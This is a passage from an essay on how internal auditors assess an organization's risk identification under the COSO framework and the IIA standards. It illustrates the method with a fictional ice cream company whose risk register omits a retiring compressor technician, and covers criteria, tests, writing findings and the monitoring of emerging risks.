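Under Principle 6, an organization considers how its business context could affect its risks. COSO begins each case in the compendium with a page describing that context. For technology companies, it lists external conditions such as regulation, cheaper rivals and shorter product life cycles, and internal ones such as the need for skilled employees. For industrial companies, it also lists the availability of skilled labor. Working through a similar list, a manager at the ice cream company would have to ask which skills were scarce locally, and might identify the risk involving the technician that way instead. Principle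 15 covers changes in context after managers have studied it.

Principle 8 is about choosing between strategies. COSO considers the most damaging risks to be those that come from the choice of strategy itself or from its poor fit with the mission. It observes that most discussion of strategic risk focuses instead on what could upset a strategy already in place, such as a late supplier or a new competitor.

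The ice cream company's plan to sell half its output to one supermarket chain illustrates all of these. The chain might pay late, which is a risk to the strategy and probably the only one an ordinary risk register would list. Dependence on one customer is a risk that comes with the strategy, even if the chain always pays on time. If the founders set up the company to supply independent local shops, the plan could succeed and still defeat the company's purpose.

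Auditors can check whether the board saw at least one real alternative to the supermarket deal, with its risks, before it chose. If the minutes contain only one proposal and a vote, the board probably treated Principle 8 as a formality. Auditors do not have to decide whether the deal is a good idea. Enterprise risk management should influence strategy, but it "does not create the entity's strategy", according to a line of the full framework that Luttenton and colleagues quote.

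In *Enabling Organizational Agility in an Age of Speed and Disruption*, another paper for COSO, Walker (2022) warns that sorting the results of internal surveys into strategic, operating and financial risks is not an analysis of strategic risk. He suggests a separate exercise that breaks the business model into its parts and challenges its main assumptions. He adds that the existing model, or the decision to leave things as they are, may itself be a risk that belongs in the risk register. Department heads are unlikely to report either of these risks in a survey.

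Under Principle 9, an organization should consider risk while it sets objectives at every level, and those objectives should support its strategy. Risk identification depends heavily on this step because managers who follow Principle 10 look only for risks to the objectives they have. If an objective is missing, the register will omit the risks to it, however thoroughly they search. Gulf Technology's trouble also began at this step. It wanted to be first to market and to satisfy its customers, but nobody had decided which goal should take priority when the two conflicted.

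According to Walker, identifying risks to strategic objectives becomes harder and less relevant in companies that experiment constantly, because their strategy may never settle. He describes one large technology company whose risk team listens to all of the chief executive's speeches and interviews to find out what the strategy is. An auditor can hardly test a risk register against a speech, so it would be better for the auditor to write down the objectives that the company seems to be pursuing and ask senior managers to confirm or correct them. Their corrections may also be informative.

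Put together, the principles and cases give an auditor six criteria.

| Criterion | Where it comes from | A sign of failure at the ice cream company |
|---|---|---|
| Managers set risks beside each objective | Principle 10 and the juice company | An objective has no risks next to it |
| Each entry has a cause, an event and an effect | COSO's form of words, with the cause added | "Inadequate maintenance cover" |
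| Managers look for risks as often as the business changes | Gulf Technology | A key supplier changes in April, and managers first discuss it in July |
| Managers examine conditions inside and outside the company | Principle 6 | Nobody has asked which skills are scarce |
| The board compares strategies and their risks before it chooses | Principle 8 | The minutes mention only the supermarket deal |
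| Managers consider risk when they set objectives, and decide which comes first | Principle 9, with the ranking added | The sales target doubles without any discussion of hygiene |

The six criteria cover how risks get into the register. Principle 11 covers how severe each risk is, and Principle 7 covers how much risk the board will accept. COSO also insists that enterprise risk management is not a checklist, and a company could meet all six criteria in form while its managers paid little attention. Still, applying the criteria tests whether risks have been left out, whereas checking that every department head has signed the quarterly review does not.

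### Harm to people outside the company

Principle 10 has the same weakness as the IIA's definition of risk, because it covers only effects on the company's own objectives. If a chemical plant poisons its neighbors, the company may record their illness in its risk register only as lawsuits, fines and bad publicity.

COSO's own material tends to support this. Gulf Technology rates every risk by its effect on reputation, market, operations, legal and regulatory position, cost and value. None of these six measures covers injury to customers. The product manager considered, among other options, launching with the untested feature and working out later how to service it. If the feature had been a battery that could catch fire, the company would have rated customers' burns by their effect on its reputation and legal position. The university in the compendium has had a series of incidents on campus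 and cyberbullying attacks. COSO lists these among the reasons for the university's disappointing enrollment and finances, because security and student support now cost more.

The same outlook appears in guidance about effects on society. *Applying enterprise risk management to environmental, social and governance-related risks* (2018), by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), extends the framework to subjects such as pollution and working conditions. WBCSD presents these as risks that can affect an entity's profitability, success and even survival. In an earlier summary, it argues that they "are business risks" and that companies should therefore include them in their risk management. This is a sensible way to persuade a finance director, but it also implies that companies could leave out harms that have no consequences for the business.

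The size of the problem depends on how much of the harm the company itself bears. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a product with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage to other people. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is about $100 million, while the expected loss to everybody together is $5 billion. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and removes the danger looks wasteful if managers count only the company's loss, but cheap if they count everybody's. An auditor who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong with counting only the company's loss.

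The framework does allow a company to make safety an objective. Mostley Machinery, a fictional manufacturer in COSO's compendium, has four company-wide objectives, one of which is "Operate in a safe and efficient manner." The principles don't confine objectives to profit, and COSO offers the framework to government agencies and social enterprises as well as to large corporations. Once other people's safety is an objective, a threat to it is a risk under Principle 10.

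A lot then depends on how the objective is worded. Mostley sells riveting machines to more than 250 companies a year. "Operate" most naturally refers to its own factories, so a worker who loses a finger at a customer's plant may fall outside the objective. Including both "safe" and "efficient" doesn't help when the two conflict. The juice company has a narrower objective, which is to follow all pesticide regulations. That protects its customers as much as the regulations do. Pesticide regulations may protect people well, but an objective like this may offer little protection from a technology that lawmakers have barely begun to regulate.

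For a frontier AI developer, a usable objective would have to name the people at risk and the harm. An example might be that no model the company releases should give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. Managers could then look for causes and events that would keep the company from meeting that objective, as they would for late deliveries. The company would still have to decide what to do when its testers want three more weeks and a rival is about to release a model. Gulf Technology gave up its customer satisfaction objective under the same pressure.

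Another defense relies on mission and values, which the framework includes from the beginning. COSO recognizes that a badly chosen strategy can lead an organization to "compromise its values, even if a strategy is successfully carried out". A developer that promises in its mission to benefit everyone could not easily treat a catastrophe that harms outsiders as somebody else's problem. The mission and values therefore give an auditor a criterion that doesn't depend on what managers put in this year's plan.

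But missions are so broad that people can use them to defend opposite decisions. A promise to bring the benefits of AI to the world could support a delay for more testing, or an early release because patients are waiting for new medicines. Organizations also write their own missions and can leave out important concerns. The university's mission is to provide "world-class academic and research opportunities", with no mention of the safety of its 30,000 students. Mission and values are most useful where a company has turned them into specific public commitments. The safety frameworks that AI developers publish, with their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, are closer to this than most mission statements.

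The weakest reply relies on the IIA's standards, which state that internal auditing strengthens an organization's ability to serve the public interest. This is a statement of purpose, not a requirement. It also concerns auditors, while managers write the objectives and the register. Standard 4.2 is firmer because it requires auditors to assess the interests of other stakeholders, but it applies to how auditors carry out their own work. In its account of the Three Lines Model, The IIA (2026) describes internal audit's task as independent assurance and advice "on achieving the organization's goals". An auditor who starts from that description is still working from the company's objectives, which is where the problem arose.

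So the framework can cover harm to outsiders, but only if the board chooses to include it in the company's objectives. An auditor in a dangerous industry should therefore read those objectives before the risk register. If none of them concerns the people the company could hurt, the auditor can report this to the board as a gap, measured against the company's mission, its public commitments or the law. If none of these provides a criterion, the auditor can still raise the issue as advice.

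Persuading a technology company to add such an objective may be hard. Luttenton and colleagues report that large technology firms tend to see enterprise risk management as bureaucracy. One risk leader told them that without a regulator's "hammer", risk management has to show a return on investment. That return can be hard to show for preventing a catastrophe, because success means that nothing happens and most of the benefit goes to people other than the company's shareholders.

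### COSO's 2026 survey and the quarrel over lists

A company can also produce a well-worded risk register that influences nothing. The figures Lamb reported come from a January 2026 survey by COSO and Crowe, which Luttenton and colleagues combined with interviews of senior risk leaders. They describe it as a global survey of risk leaders and practitioners, but don't give the sample size or response rate, or say how they chose respondents.

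Among respondents, 98 percent wanted enterprise risk management to have a more strategic role, and 7 percent said it was fully integrated into strategic decisions. Asked how people in their organizations mostly saw it, 28 percent said as a strategic partner and 54 percent said as a compliance or assurance function.

Without a sample size, nobody can tell how precise the 7 percent figure is. If 100 randomly sampled people had answered, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percent. But people who answer a survey about risk management are unlikely to be a random sample. Crowe also sells advice on the problem the survey describes.

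Other surveys give more favorable results, partly because their questions were less demanding. The IIA cites one by the consulting firm Baker Tilly and the Internal Audit Foundation in which 6 in 10 programs connected with strategic planning. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Are Leaders Flying Blind on Risk?* reports that 57 percent of 567 risk professionals agreed that information about risk guided decisions on expansion or process improvement. A program can "connect with" planning by sending one report a year, so the first result is consistent with very few programs being fully integrated. Together, the three results suggest that most organizations have some link between risk management and strategy, but few have a strong one.

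None of these figures measures how well organizations identify risks. The survey of 331 executives behind AICPA & CIMA's *2026 State of Risk Oversight Report* (2026) comes a little closer. The Accountant reports that 74 percent of the executives had faced a significant operational surprise in the past five years. Some of those surprises may already have been in a risk register with a low rating. Still, a board that is told its register is complete might ask how many of the company's recent surprises were listed in it beforehand.

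Norman Marks thinks the risk register is the wrong thing to work on. In *New COSO ERM guidance*, a review of the Crowe paper, Marks (2026) complains that too much practice and guidance is about "managing a list of risks" instead of managing the business. He argues that organizations take risks when they make decisions, so a list that people update separately has little to do with the risks they run. In another post, Marks calls on COSO and the International Organization for Standardization to lead the move away from "enterprise list management", and compares periodic review to checking the traffic around you only every 15 minutes.

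COSO has moved somewhat closer to his position. Luttenton and colleagues open their paper with a director who receives a colored chart and a list of 25 top risks and cannot tell what she is expected to do. They advise managers to discuss risks in the meetings where they approve money and plans, and to judge a document by whether it improves a decision. They also observe that no executive wants to be responsible for a high risk score, so people negotiate the ratings down without reducing the risk.

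Marks is right to criticize a risk register that nobody uses, but his alternative fits catastrophic risks less well. *Moving From ‘Doom Management’ to Effective Risk Management*, a similar article on the website of NACD, an American directors' association, recommends that organizations estimate their likelihood of achieving their objectives and act where it is unacceptable. A 99 percent chance of success sounds excellent for a new ice cream flavor, but it is appalling if the remaining 1 percent is an epidemic, and a manager who thinks mainly about success may never look closely at that 1 percent. Rare disasters also don't come up naturally in most meetings. With a separate list, somebody at least has to write them down, and an auditor can check the list for omissions.

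The Crowe paper has a related weakness. Luttenton and colleagues repeatedly tell risk managers that completeness is not the goal, and recommend a program that one person could run in five hours a week. Luttenton adds, in a statement quoted by Bramwell (2026) in *COSO Releases Guidance on Enterprise Risk Management*, that such programs "don't need to be perfect, just effective". This advice is reasonable for deciding what to show a board that has 15 minutes, but risky for deciding what to look for, because a company that searches only for risks likely to change this quarter's decisions will seldom find one that has never happened. The company can keep a longer list in addition to the short one it shows the board, and the auditor should ask who decides which risks stay off the short list.

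## Carrying out an audit of risk identification

Suppose the ice cream company's board makes risk identification a separate subject in the audit plan and gives its outside internal audit firm fifteen working days to audit it. Two auditors start in November. They follow the steps in the IIA's standards, from understanding the activity to reporting the results, and can return to an earlier step if they learn something that changes it.

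### Understanding the process and setting the scope

Under Standard 13.2, auditors must understand how an activity should work and then assess the risks to its objectives. Just as the risks for the cold store are whatever could let the ice cream melt, the risks for risk identification are whatever could keep managers from finding out about a risk. The IIA's *Assessing the Risk Management Process*, a practice guide from March 2019, groups these risks under culture, governance and process. Its examples include bad news that isn't reported upward, managers who don't discuss risk in their meetings, and departments that rate similar risks on different scales. Standard 13.2 also requires auditors to consider fraud, which here might mean a manager keeping a risk out of the register to protect a bonus.

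Before interviewing anyone, the auditors read board minutes, strategy documents and the business cases for large projects, as the IIA suggests. The IIA observes that people often describe risks in papers that nobody thinks of as risk assessments. For example, the business case for a new production line may explain why the line could earn less than planned. If that risk isn't in the risk register, the identification process may be missing risks that people in the organization already know about.

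They also ask managers what the process is for, because a key issue in the 2019 guide is whether managers have set any objectives for risk management. The finance manager replies that the bank wanted to see a register when it renewed the company's loan. This answer suggests that nobody has the job of looking for new risks.

Standard 13.3 requires the auditors to write down the engagement's objectives and its boundaries, such as the locations, systems and period it covers. Their objective is to determine whether the process identifies the key risks to the company's objectives, and they cover the past four quarters. Reviewing the risk register would be a poor objective, because they could do that without looking at anything else. The company has eighty employees, so they can include all of it. The IIA accepts that auditors of a larger company might have to limit the work to certain units, locations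 or strategic objectives. Limiting it by objective is usually best, because an objective such as on-time delivery involves several departments, and risks that don't belong to any one department are easy to miss.

The 2019 guide also sets a minimum scope, which is too small for an audit of risk identification. Under it, auditors confirm only that people follow the existing risk-related processes and that these processes comply with outside requirements. At the ice cream company, they would collect the forms on which six department heads each confirmed four quarterly reviews, find all 24 signed, and report no exceptions. This would test only whether people fill in the forms. A 2024 article that The IIA has cited lists an overemphasis on reporting among seven common problems with enterprise risk management, and auditors who count forms make that problem worse.

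Managers sometimes try to narrow the scope. If the operations manager asks the auditors to exclude the maintenance staff, the auditors must first try to resolve the matter with management. If that fails, the chief audit executive must take it to the board. Standard 15.1 requires the final report to explain any limitation that remains.

### Choosing the criteria

The auditors now need criteria that the process could fail to meet. Standard 13.4 requires them first to assess whether the company's board and senior managers have set adequate criteria and, if so, to use those. The IIA considers criteria adequate when they are relevant, fit the objectives of the organization and the activity, and produce reliable comparisons.

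The company's rule about quarterly reviews is relevant and easy to check. But a register with 3 entries and one with 300 could both pass, so auditors cannot use the rule to judge whether managers are finding the key risks. When criteria are inadequate in this way, auditors must identify appropriate ones "through discussion with the board and/or senior management". They can look to published frameworks and industry rules.

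COSO's framework suits the job because Principle 10 ties each risk to an objective. Managers may object that they never adopted it, but they could say the same of ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's risk management guidelines, which are also more general. Compliance Week's report on an earlier IIA guide to auditing with ISO 31000 lists the principles that risk management should be systematic, suit the organization and use the best available information. The last principle is useful here because the maintenance staff know more about the compressor than the operations manager does, and an auditor can find out whether anybody asked them. However, two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a company is "systematic".

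Sector rules are the hardest criteria for managers to dispute, since many have the force of law. Food safety law in many countries requires manufacturers to analyze the hazards in their production. This gives auditors a firm criterion for checking whether managers have identified risks such as bacterial contamination, but the law does not cover commercial risks such as dependence on one supermarket chain.

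The auditors therefore use the food safety rules where they apply and COSO for the rest. The choice between COSO and ISO 31000 matters less than turning either one into statements specific enough to test. The auditors discuss a short list of these with the managers and then with the board. One of them reads:

> For each objective, managers list the people, equipment and suppliers it depends on, and record any whose loss would cause the company to miss it.

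A weakness of Standard 13.4 is that the words "and/or" let auditors settle the criteria with senior managers alone, although those managers run the process under audit and have a reason to prefer an easy test. The standard does not specify whose view prevails if auditors and managers disagree. Auditors who meet resistance would do well to take the question to the board. The IIA also advises them to document the agreed criteria, so that managers cannot challenge them after the results are known.

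The IIA notes that a discussion about missing criteria may lead auditors to provide advisory services instead. The 2019 guide similarly recommends consulting work for less mature organizations. Advice may be kinder and more useful to managers, but auditors who give it do not have to produce findings. The boards of companies with the weakest processes could therefore be the ones that never receive an auditor's conclusion about those processes.

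### Maturity levels

In its 2019 guide, the IIA recommends starting with a maturity model, a scale on which auditors rate an organization's risk management. They then compare the rating with the level the board wants. The guide's example has five levels.

| Level | How the organization treats risk |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | People see risk as the auditors' business |
| 2. Repeatable | Business managers consider risk when a need arises |
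| 3. Defined | Auditors and control staff share information and use the same terms |
| 4. Managed | Risk is part of strategic planning, and staff know the risk appetite |
| 5. Optimized | Risk is part of every decision, goal and pay scheme |

The ice cream company would probably be at level 2. That may be enough, since the IIA accepts that a solid 2 or 3 suits many organizations. A scale like this helps a board decide how much effort to put into risk management, and it keeps auditors from giving a small company recommendations meant for a bank.

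It is a poor measure of risk identification because none of the five levels depends on how many of its key risks an organization has found. A company could reach level 5 by linking managers' pay to the risks in its register, even if the register omits the technician. The link might even make omissions more likely, because a manager whose bonus depends on the listed risks has a reason to keep the list short.

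The levels are also not in a clear order. In the guide's detailed descriptions, an organization at level 2 has documented its risk appetite and assesses risks consistently, while one at level 3 has only "vaguely defined" its appetite and may assess risks as needed. An auditor who relied on those descriptions could tell a board that its company had moved up a level when its risk management had become less disciplined.

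Marks criticizes the 2019 guide on other grounds. He prefers the IIA's 2010 guide on ISO 31000, which covers whether risk management meets the organization's needs and whether managers know which risks to pursue and which to avoid. That guide would be a better basis for a maturity model, but the model still would not test a risk register for omissions. The IIA's *Assessing the Risk Management Process, 2nd Edition* (2024), which aligns the 2019 guide with the current standards, keeps maturity as a main theme.

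The auditors at the ice cream company report a maturity level to the board in one paragraph and spend most of their time on tests.

### Tests that start outside the register

Standard 13.6 requires a written work program that sets out the criteria for each objective, the tasks, the methods and tools, and who will do what. The chief audit executive must approve it before the work starts. For risk identification, the program depends mostly on where each test begins. Auditors can check whether an entry in the register is accurate by starting from that entry, but to find missing risks they have to start from something outside the register and check whether it was included.

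In a walk-through, auditors follow one case through a process from beginning to end. They could start with an entry in the risk register, such as "New flavors do not sell", and trace who raised it, who worded it and who agreed to add it. This would show how the process works when it succeeds. They learn more by picking ten items from complaints, insurance claims and the maintenance log, and following each one forward. Suppose four of the ten reached the register. The other six may have been trivial, so the auditors ask where each one stopped and who decided that it should. They find that two stopped with a department head, because the quarterly form only has space for updates to existing entries.

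Interviews below management can reveal risks that staff know about and managers don't. The 2019 guide describes a top-down approach, through directors and senior managers, and a bottom-up one. The IIA warns that the top-down approach yields little detail and that senior people's views may not represent everyone else's. The bottom-up approach typically involves line managers and supervisors, but at this company the interviews need to go further down, because the people who know about the technician are the two mechanics who work beside her when she visits.

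Auditors who chose interviewees at random would probably miss the few employees who know about a particular risk. If 2 of the 80 employees know about it, 12 random interviews have only about a 28 percent chance of including at least one of them. In its advice on gathering information, the IIA tells auditors to make samples as representative as they can. That works for checking payroll records, but in an audit of risk identification the auditors should instead interview the people who run, repair, buy or clean whatever each objective depends on.

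Auditors also have to make it safe for staff to talk about risks. The 2019 guide suggests checking past ethics and compliance investigations for signs of retaliation against people who reported risks. If staff have seen a colleague suffer for reporting a risk, auditors can't conclude much from interviews in which nobody raises one.

The auditors still have to confirm what a mechanic tells them. Under Standard 14.1, information is considered more reliable when auditors obtain it directly or from an independent source, and when other information corroborates it. So they call the technician, who confirms that she is retiring, and then three repair firms, none of which services that model.

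To trace objectives to risks, the auditors start from the strategy that the board approved rather than the headings in the register. For each objective, they ask what has to go right and look for an entry that covers each answer. Tracing from risks back to objectives can reveal entries about a product that the company no longer sells, which suggests that nobody has read the register carefully for some time.

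Risks can also disappear from the register. The auditors compare last January's version with the current one and ask who removed each missing entry and why. A manager who can delete his own department's risks without anyone else's agreement can also hide them. Merged entries are harder to notice. If somebody combines "Compressor breaks down" and "Power fails" into "Cold store fails", the new entry may list the generator as the response but omit the repair arrangements. The auditors cannot make this comparison if the register is a spreadsheet that people overwrite every quarter. Standard 14.1 then requires them to decide whether the lack of evidence is itself a finding, and in this case it should be.

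### Comparing two lists

None of these tests gives an overall picture of what managers have missed. To get one, the auditors make their own list of key risks and compare it with management's. In the 2019 guide, the IIA mentions this comparison as a check on the completeness of managers' work only in its description of level 5. That makes some sense, since an organization at level 1 may have no list to compare, but the comparison is just as useful at a company with an ordinary register and process.

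Auditors have to compile their list of risks separately from management's. At the planning stage, the guide allows auditors of a mature organization to use managers' risk assessment instead of making their own. That saves time in an audit of the cold store, but in an audit of risk identification it means comparing management's list with itself, which can't reveal any missing risks. Auditors can make the same mistake less obviously by reading the register first and then brainstorming a list that follows its headings.

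Standard 13.2 makes complete separation difficult because it requires auditors to gather information about the organization's risks while they plan. Two auditors can easily solve this if one reads the register and plans the engagement, and the other makes the list without having seen the register.

The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, a 2025 guide, describes how auditors can build such a list. They read strategy papers and process maps, interview people, hold workshops, and look at risk reports from other companies in the industry. Some organizations check the result against an extract from the personnel system to make sure that it covers every unit and role. The guide also recommends informal conversations, which can supply details that people leave out of formal meetings. It advises auditors to use the same risk categories as management, which helps the two sides coordinate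 but weakens this test. If managers have no category for people who are hard to replace, auditors who use the same categories are likely to miss the technician too.

Auditors should probably do at least part of this work in a group. *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships* (Nkansa, Barr-Pulliam and Walker, 2025) reports an experiment in which internal auditors who brainstormed together identified better fraud risks. Fraud is only one of the risks a company faces, so the result offers only modest support. At the ice cream company, the auditor who hasn't seen the register invites two colleagues from the firm to join her for an afternoon.

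Management lists 15 key risks and the auditors list 18, with 13 in common. Managers appear to have missed five risks, more than a quarter of the auditors' list. The auditors look into each of the five before they report anything.

| On the auditors' list only | What they find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A power cut lasts more than a day | It falls under "Cold store fails", and the generator deals with it | Covered |
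| The price of milk jumps | It falls under "Ingredients cost more than planned", and a fixed-price contract deals with it | Covered |
| The delivery firm runs short of drivers | It falls under "Deliveries arrive late", and a second firm is on call | Covered |
| The river floods the factory | Managers rejected it in May after a survey put the site well above any recorded flood | Considered and rejected |
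| The only compressor technician retires | No entry deals with it | Missing |

The auditors count a risk as covered by a broader entry only if the response listed for that entry would deal with the risk. Otherwise, managers could claim that a single vague entry, such as "Something goes wrong", covered every risk. The operations manager argues that "Cold store fails" already includes the technician's retirement, but the response listed for that entry would not replace her.

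The auditors treat the flood differently. Managers considered it and recorded why they left it out, so the process worked. The auditors read the survey to check that it supports the decision. If it didn't, the auditors could criticize managers' judgment, but that would be a different finding from an omission. A rejection with no recorded reason would be harder to accept, because nobody could tell it apart from an oversight.

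Management's list also has two risks that the auditors missed. The lease on the cold store ends in two years, and a rival has complained about the name of a flavor. Only the managing director and the company's lawyer had dealt with these matters, and the auditors hadn't asked them about either one. The auditors add both risks to their own assessment. The misses should also make them less confident in their list, which is only a second attempt at the same task.

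### Writing the finding

Standard 14.2 defines a potential finding as a difference between the criteria and the condition (the actual state of the activity). Standard 14.3 then requires auditors to work out the finding's significance and potential effects and, where possible, identify its root cause with managers. The auditors write up the missing risk as follows.

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Condition | The register has no entry for the loss of the only technician in the region who can repair the cold store's compressor. She retires in the spring. No response in the register would deal with a compressor failure after that. |
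| Criteria | For each objective, managers list the people, equipment and suppliers it depends on, and record any whose loss would cause the company to miss it. The board agreed to this criterion in November. |
| Cause | Only department heads can propose entries, and their quarterly form has no space for new risks. Two mechanics have known about the retirement since August but had no way to raise it. |
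| Effect | If the compressor fails in summer, stock worth up to $200,000 could melt before anybody repairs it, and the company would miss its delivery target. |

The cause is the most valuable part. To find it, the auditors keep asking why. The register has no entry because nobody proposed one. Nobody proposed one because the form has no question about new risks, and the finance manager designed it that way to satisfy the bank. If the auditors had stopped at the first answer, they would have recommended adding an entry to the register, and the next risk that only the mechanics knew about would be left out in the same way.

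Auditors judge significance by likelihood and impact. If a breakdown without the technician cost the full $200,000, instead of the usual $50,000, the expected loss from the cold store would rise from about $10,000 a year to about $40,000. This estimate is rough, since not every breakdown involves the compressor or happens in summer, but it is enough to show that the risk is significant for a company of this size. Auditors must therefore report it as a finding.

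One missing risk can outweigh the other 17, so identifying 17 of 18 risks, or 94 percent, isn't necessarily a good result, even if the operations manager says it is. The cause of the omission also matters more than the count, because the form could have kept out other risks that the auditors didn't think of either.

If the two sides still disagree after discussion, Standard 13.1 does not require the auditors to change their results without a valid reason, and both sides can state their positions in the report. The report must also name the people responsible for addressing each finding and give the planned dates. Here the operations manager will arrange for the technician to train a successor by February, and the finance manager will redesign the form by the end of the year. If the operations manager adds the missing entry before the report comes out, the auditors must acknowledge this, but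 the finding still stands because the form is unchanged.

### An opinion on the process and an opinion on the register

The conclusion that Standard 14.5 requires can be about the process or about the register, and the evidence for the two is different.

Auditors can use records, interviews and walk-throughs to support an opinion on whether the way managers look for risks meets the criteria. They can't support an opinion that the register contains every key risk, because no amount of testing can establish that. Finding a key risk that isn't listed proves that the register is incomplete, but if the auditors find none in the time they have, one may still be missing. The quality of the process doesn't show whether the register is complete either, since a good process can miss a risk and a careless one can list them all by luck.

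Some descriptions of the work do not make this difference clear. eCampusOntario's *Risk Management*, a textbook chapter, says that internal auditors determine whether the processes for identifying risks are adequate and comprehensive. A director who hears "comprehensive" will probably take it to mean nothing is missing.

Auditors can make the same mistake when comparing lists if they use the overlap to estimate how many risks nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic can be applied to two lists. Managers had identified 17 of the auditors' 18 risks, counting the three under broader entries and the one they rejected, plus two others, for a total of 19. If they found 17 out of every 18 risks that exist, the total would be 19 × 18 ÷ 17, or about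 20.1. The two lists together contain 20, so this method gives an estimate of about 0.1 risks missed by both auditors and managers.

They should not put that figure in the report. The method assumes that the two lists are independent and that every risk is equally easy to find. Both lists came from the same eighty people and many of the same documents, so a risk that nobody at the company had thought of would be missing from both. Obvious risks are also easier to find than obscure ones, which may be missing from both lists. Close agreement between the lists can therefore mean either that both are nearly complete or that both omit the same risks.

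A conclusion that the evidence does support might read like this:

> Managers reviewed the register every quarter, as company policy requires. The process needs improvement because risks known to operating staff do not reach the people who maintain the register. It missed one key risk for this reason. We compared the register with a list we made separately. We cannot show that either list contains every key risk.

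The first sentence credits managers for what they did, and the last gives the board much the same warning as the former Standard 1220.A3.

### Research on how well these audits work

Researchers have hardly tested whether audits of this kind find missing risks. Nkansa and colleagues reviewed 77 studies, published between 2004 and 2024, of internal audit's role in enterprise risk management. Six used archival data, and most of the others used surveys, experiments or a mixture of methods. The reviewers explain that outsiders have little access to data on internal auditors' work, such as their budgets and the opinions in their reports.

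They class 34 of the studies as research on assurance. Judging by their summaries, none of the 34 measures how many risks auditors found that managers had missed. The researchers looked instead at matters such as the quality of financial reporting, the maturity of the internal audit function, and whether external auditors rely on its work. A 2023 study comes closer, finding that internal auditors who used technology-based techniques identified more significant risk factors. Another suggests that internal auditors side with managers less readily than external auditors do when judging weaknesses in controls. That is encouraging for anyone who has to tell an operations manager that a broad entry doesn't count, but it concerns weaknesses that have already been found.

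Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020), in *Are internal audits associated with reductions in perceived risk?*, compared ratings from the heads of audited and unaudited units. The heads of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk and a greater improvement in performance. This is good evidence that managers feel better off after an audit, but a good audit of risk identification could raise perceived risk. When the auditors tell the operations manager about the technician, her perception of risk should rise, at least until she has trained a successor. Auditors who missed the problem and gave the cold store a clean report would score better on this measure.

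A direct test of how well auditors find missing risks seems feasible. Researchers could build a detailed simulated company, with documents and actors playing the staff, and leave several serious risks out of its risk register. They could then give audit teams the same number of days and count how many of the missing risks each team found. They could also compare teams that had read the register first with teams that had not. The experiment would measure only how well auditors find risks that the researchers had thought of.

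## Checking how an organization notices emerging risks

By comparing their list with management's, the auditors learned what the ice cream company's risk register lacked in November. By February, a supplier may have a new owner or a new food law may have passed, and the comparison will be out of date. Changes like these bring emerging risks, which are new or are changing in ways people don't yet understand well. To judge how a company notices them, auditors need to know how quickly employees pass on new information, as well as what the register contains.

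Managers need a process for noticing new risks so that they can respond in time, and auditors need their own to decide what to audit. In Standard 9.4, the IIA advises but does not require the chief audit executive to set up a process for finding and assessing new and emerging risks that may belong in the audit plan. The IIA does not set out the steps.

Auditors who look for new risks only once a year are poorly placed to criticize managers for looking only once a quarter. Keeping their own search separate from the managers' also lets auditors compare when each group recorded a risk. If the auditors recorded a new labeling rule in March and managers recorded it in July, managers were four months behind. The auditors should still have told managers about the rule in March and noted whether managers already knew.

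### Which changes should prompt a fresh look

Principle 15 of COSO's 2017 framework, "Assesses Substantial Change", is that an organization "identifies and assesses changes that may substantially affect strategy and business objectives". Managers applying it start from a change and work out which objectives it affects, whereas under Principle 10 they start from an objective and look for what threatens it.

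The word "substantially" causes difficulty because nobody can tell whether a change is substantial until somebody has assessed it. A company therefore needs a list of changes that it always assesses. COSO's *Compliance Risk Management*, which applies the framework to the risk of breaking laws and ethical rules, has a usable list that covers changes in strategy and objectives, in people, processes and technology, and in regulation and society's expectations. A similar principle in COSO's 2013 internal control framework adds rapid growth, the physical environment and the attitudes of new leaders.

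| Change | Example at the ice cream company | Why it needs a look |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The company starts selling to hospitals | Infection is more dangerous to patients |
| Leadership | A new managing director pays bonuses for output | Staff may hurry the tests on each batch |
| Technology | A new machine fills tubs four times as fast | A wrong setting spoils four times as many tubs before anybody notices |
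| Suppliers | An ingredient comes from a different factory | The factory may handle nuts |
| Law | A city limits sugar in school food | Some products lose a market |
| Physical surroundings | A builder raises the opposite river bank | Managers rejected the flood risk on the basis of an older survey |

An auditor can use such a table as evaluation criteria. For each change in the past year, a dated note should show that somebody considered its effect on the objectives.

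Lists like this work best for changes that somebody decides on or announces, and less well for gradual or unplanned ones. If the supermarket chain's share of sales rises from 20 to 50 percent over three years, no single month brings a substantial change, so managers need a threshold, say 30 percent, at which they have to discuss it. At a frontier AI developer, a model may come out of training with an ability that its makers did not intend. "New technologies" covers that only loosely, so the developer would do better to list unexpected test results as a separate trigger.

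### Who looks, and what becomes of the things they see

Auditors can begin by asking who watches for each kind of change, and how often. Walker describes companies that use AI to search news and social media for patterns, and others that rely on workshops about events that seem barely imaginable. His simplest suggestion is to compare the company's risks with those that competitors and risk specialists publish. He warns that a company relying only on internal surveys or workshops is likely to miss risks from outside. At the ice cream company, the quality manager reads food recall notices every week, but only a purchasing clerk reads suppliers' letters, and she looks for price changes.

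How often an organization should check for a risk depends on how quickly that risk could do damage, which COSO calls its velocity. COSO's example is a serious food safety violation that closes a plant at once. A yearly check is enough for the aging of the local workforce but far too infrequent for contamination.

Some risk reviews should happen outside the regular schedule. Luttenton and colleagues argue that a yearly strategy cycle with quarterly risk reports is no longer enough. They recommend that managers approving a large project record the assumptions behind it, the triggers that would force them to reconsider, and who is responsible for watching for those triggers. An auditor can then find a trigger that was met during the year and check whether the review took place. This requires triggers specific enough that managers can't deny they were met. A company that sells to a supermarket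 could use "the supermarket pays more than 30 days late" rather than "a significant deterioration in the relationship with the supermarket".

A warning may reach a senior person who cannot interpret it. Walker describes an insurance company whose chief risk officer saw indicators rising on her dashboard months after the company had set up many fast-moving project teams. She was not involved with the teams and could not tell that one of their new products had caused the rise. The company was exposed for six months until an outside consultant found the cause. Auditors should therefore check whether the person who receives a warning can interpret it or knows whom to ask. In another organization, the head of risk management talks directly to project teams instead of to 20 executives. Walker also wants risk staff to be free to approach an executive committee at any time of year.

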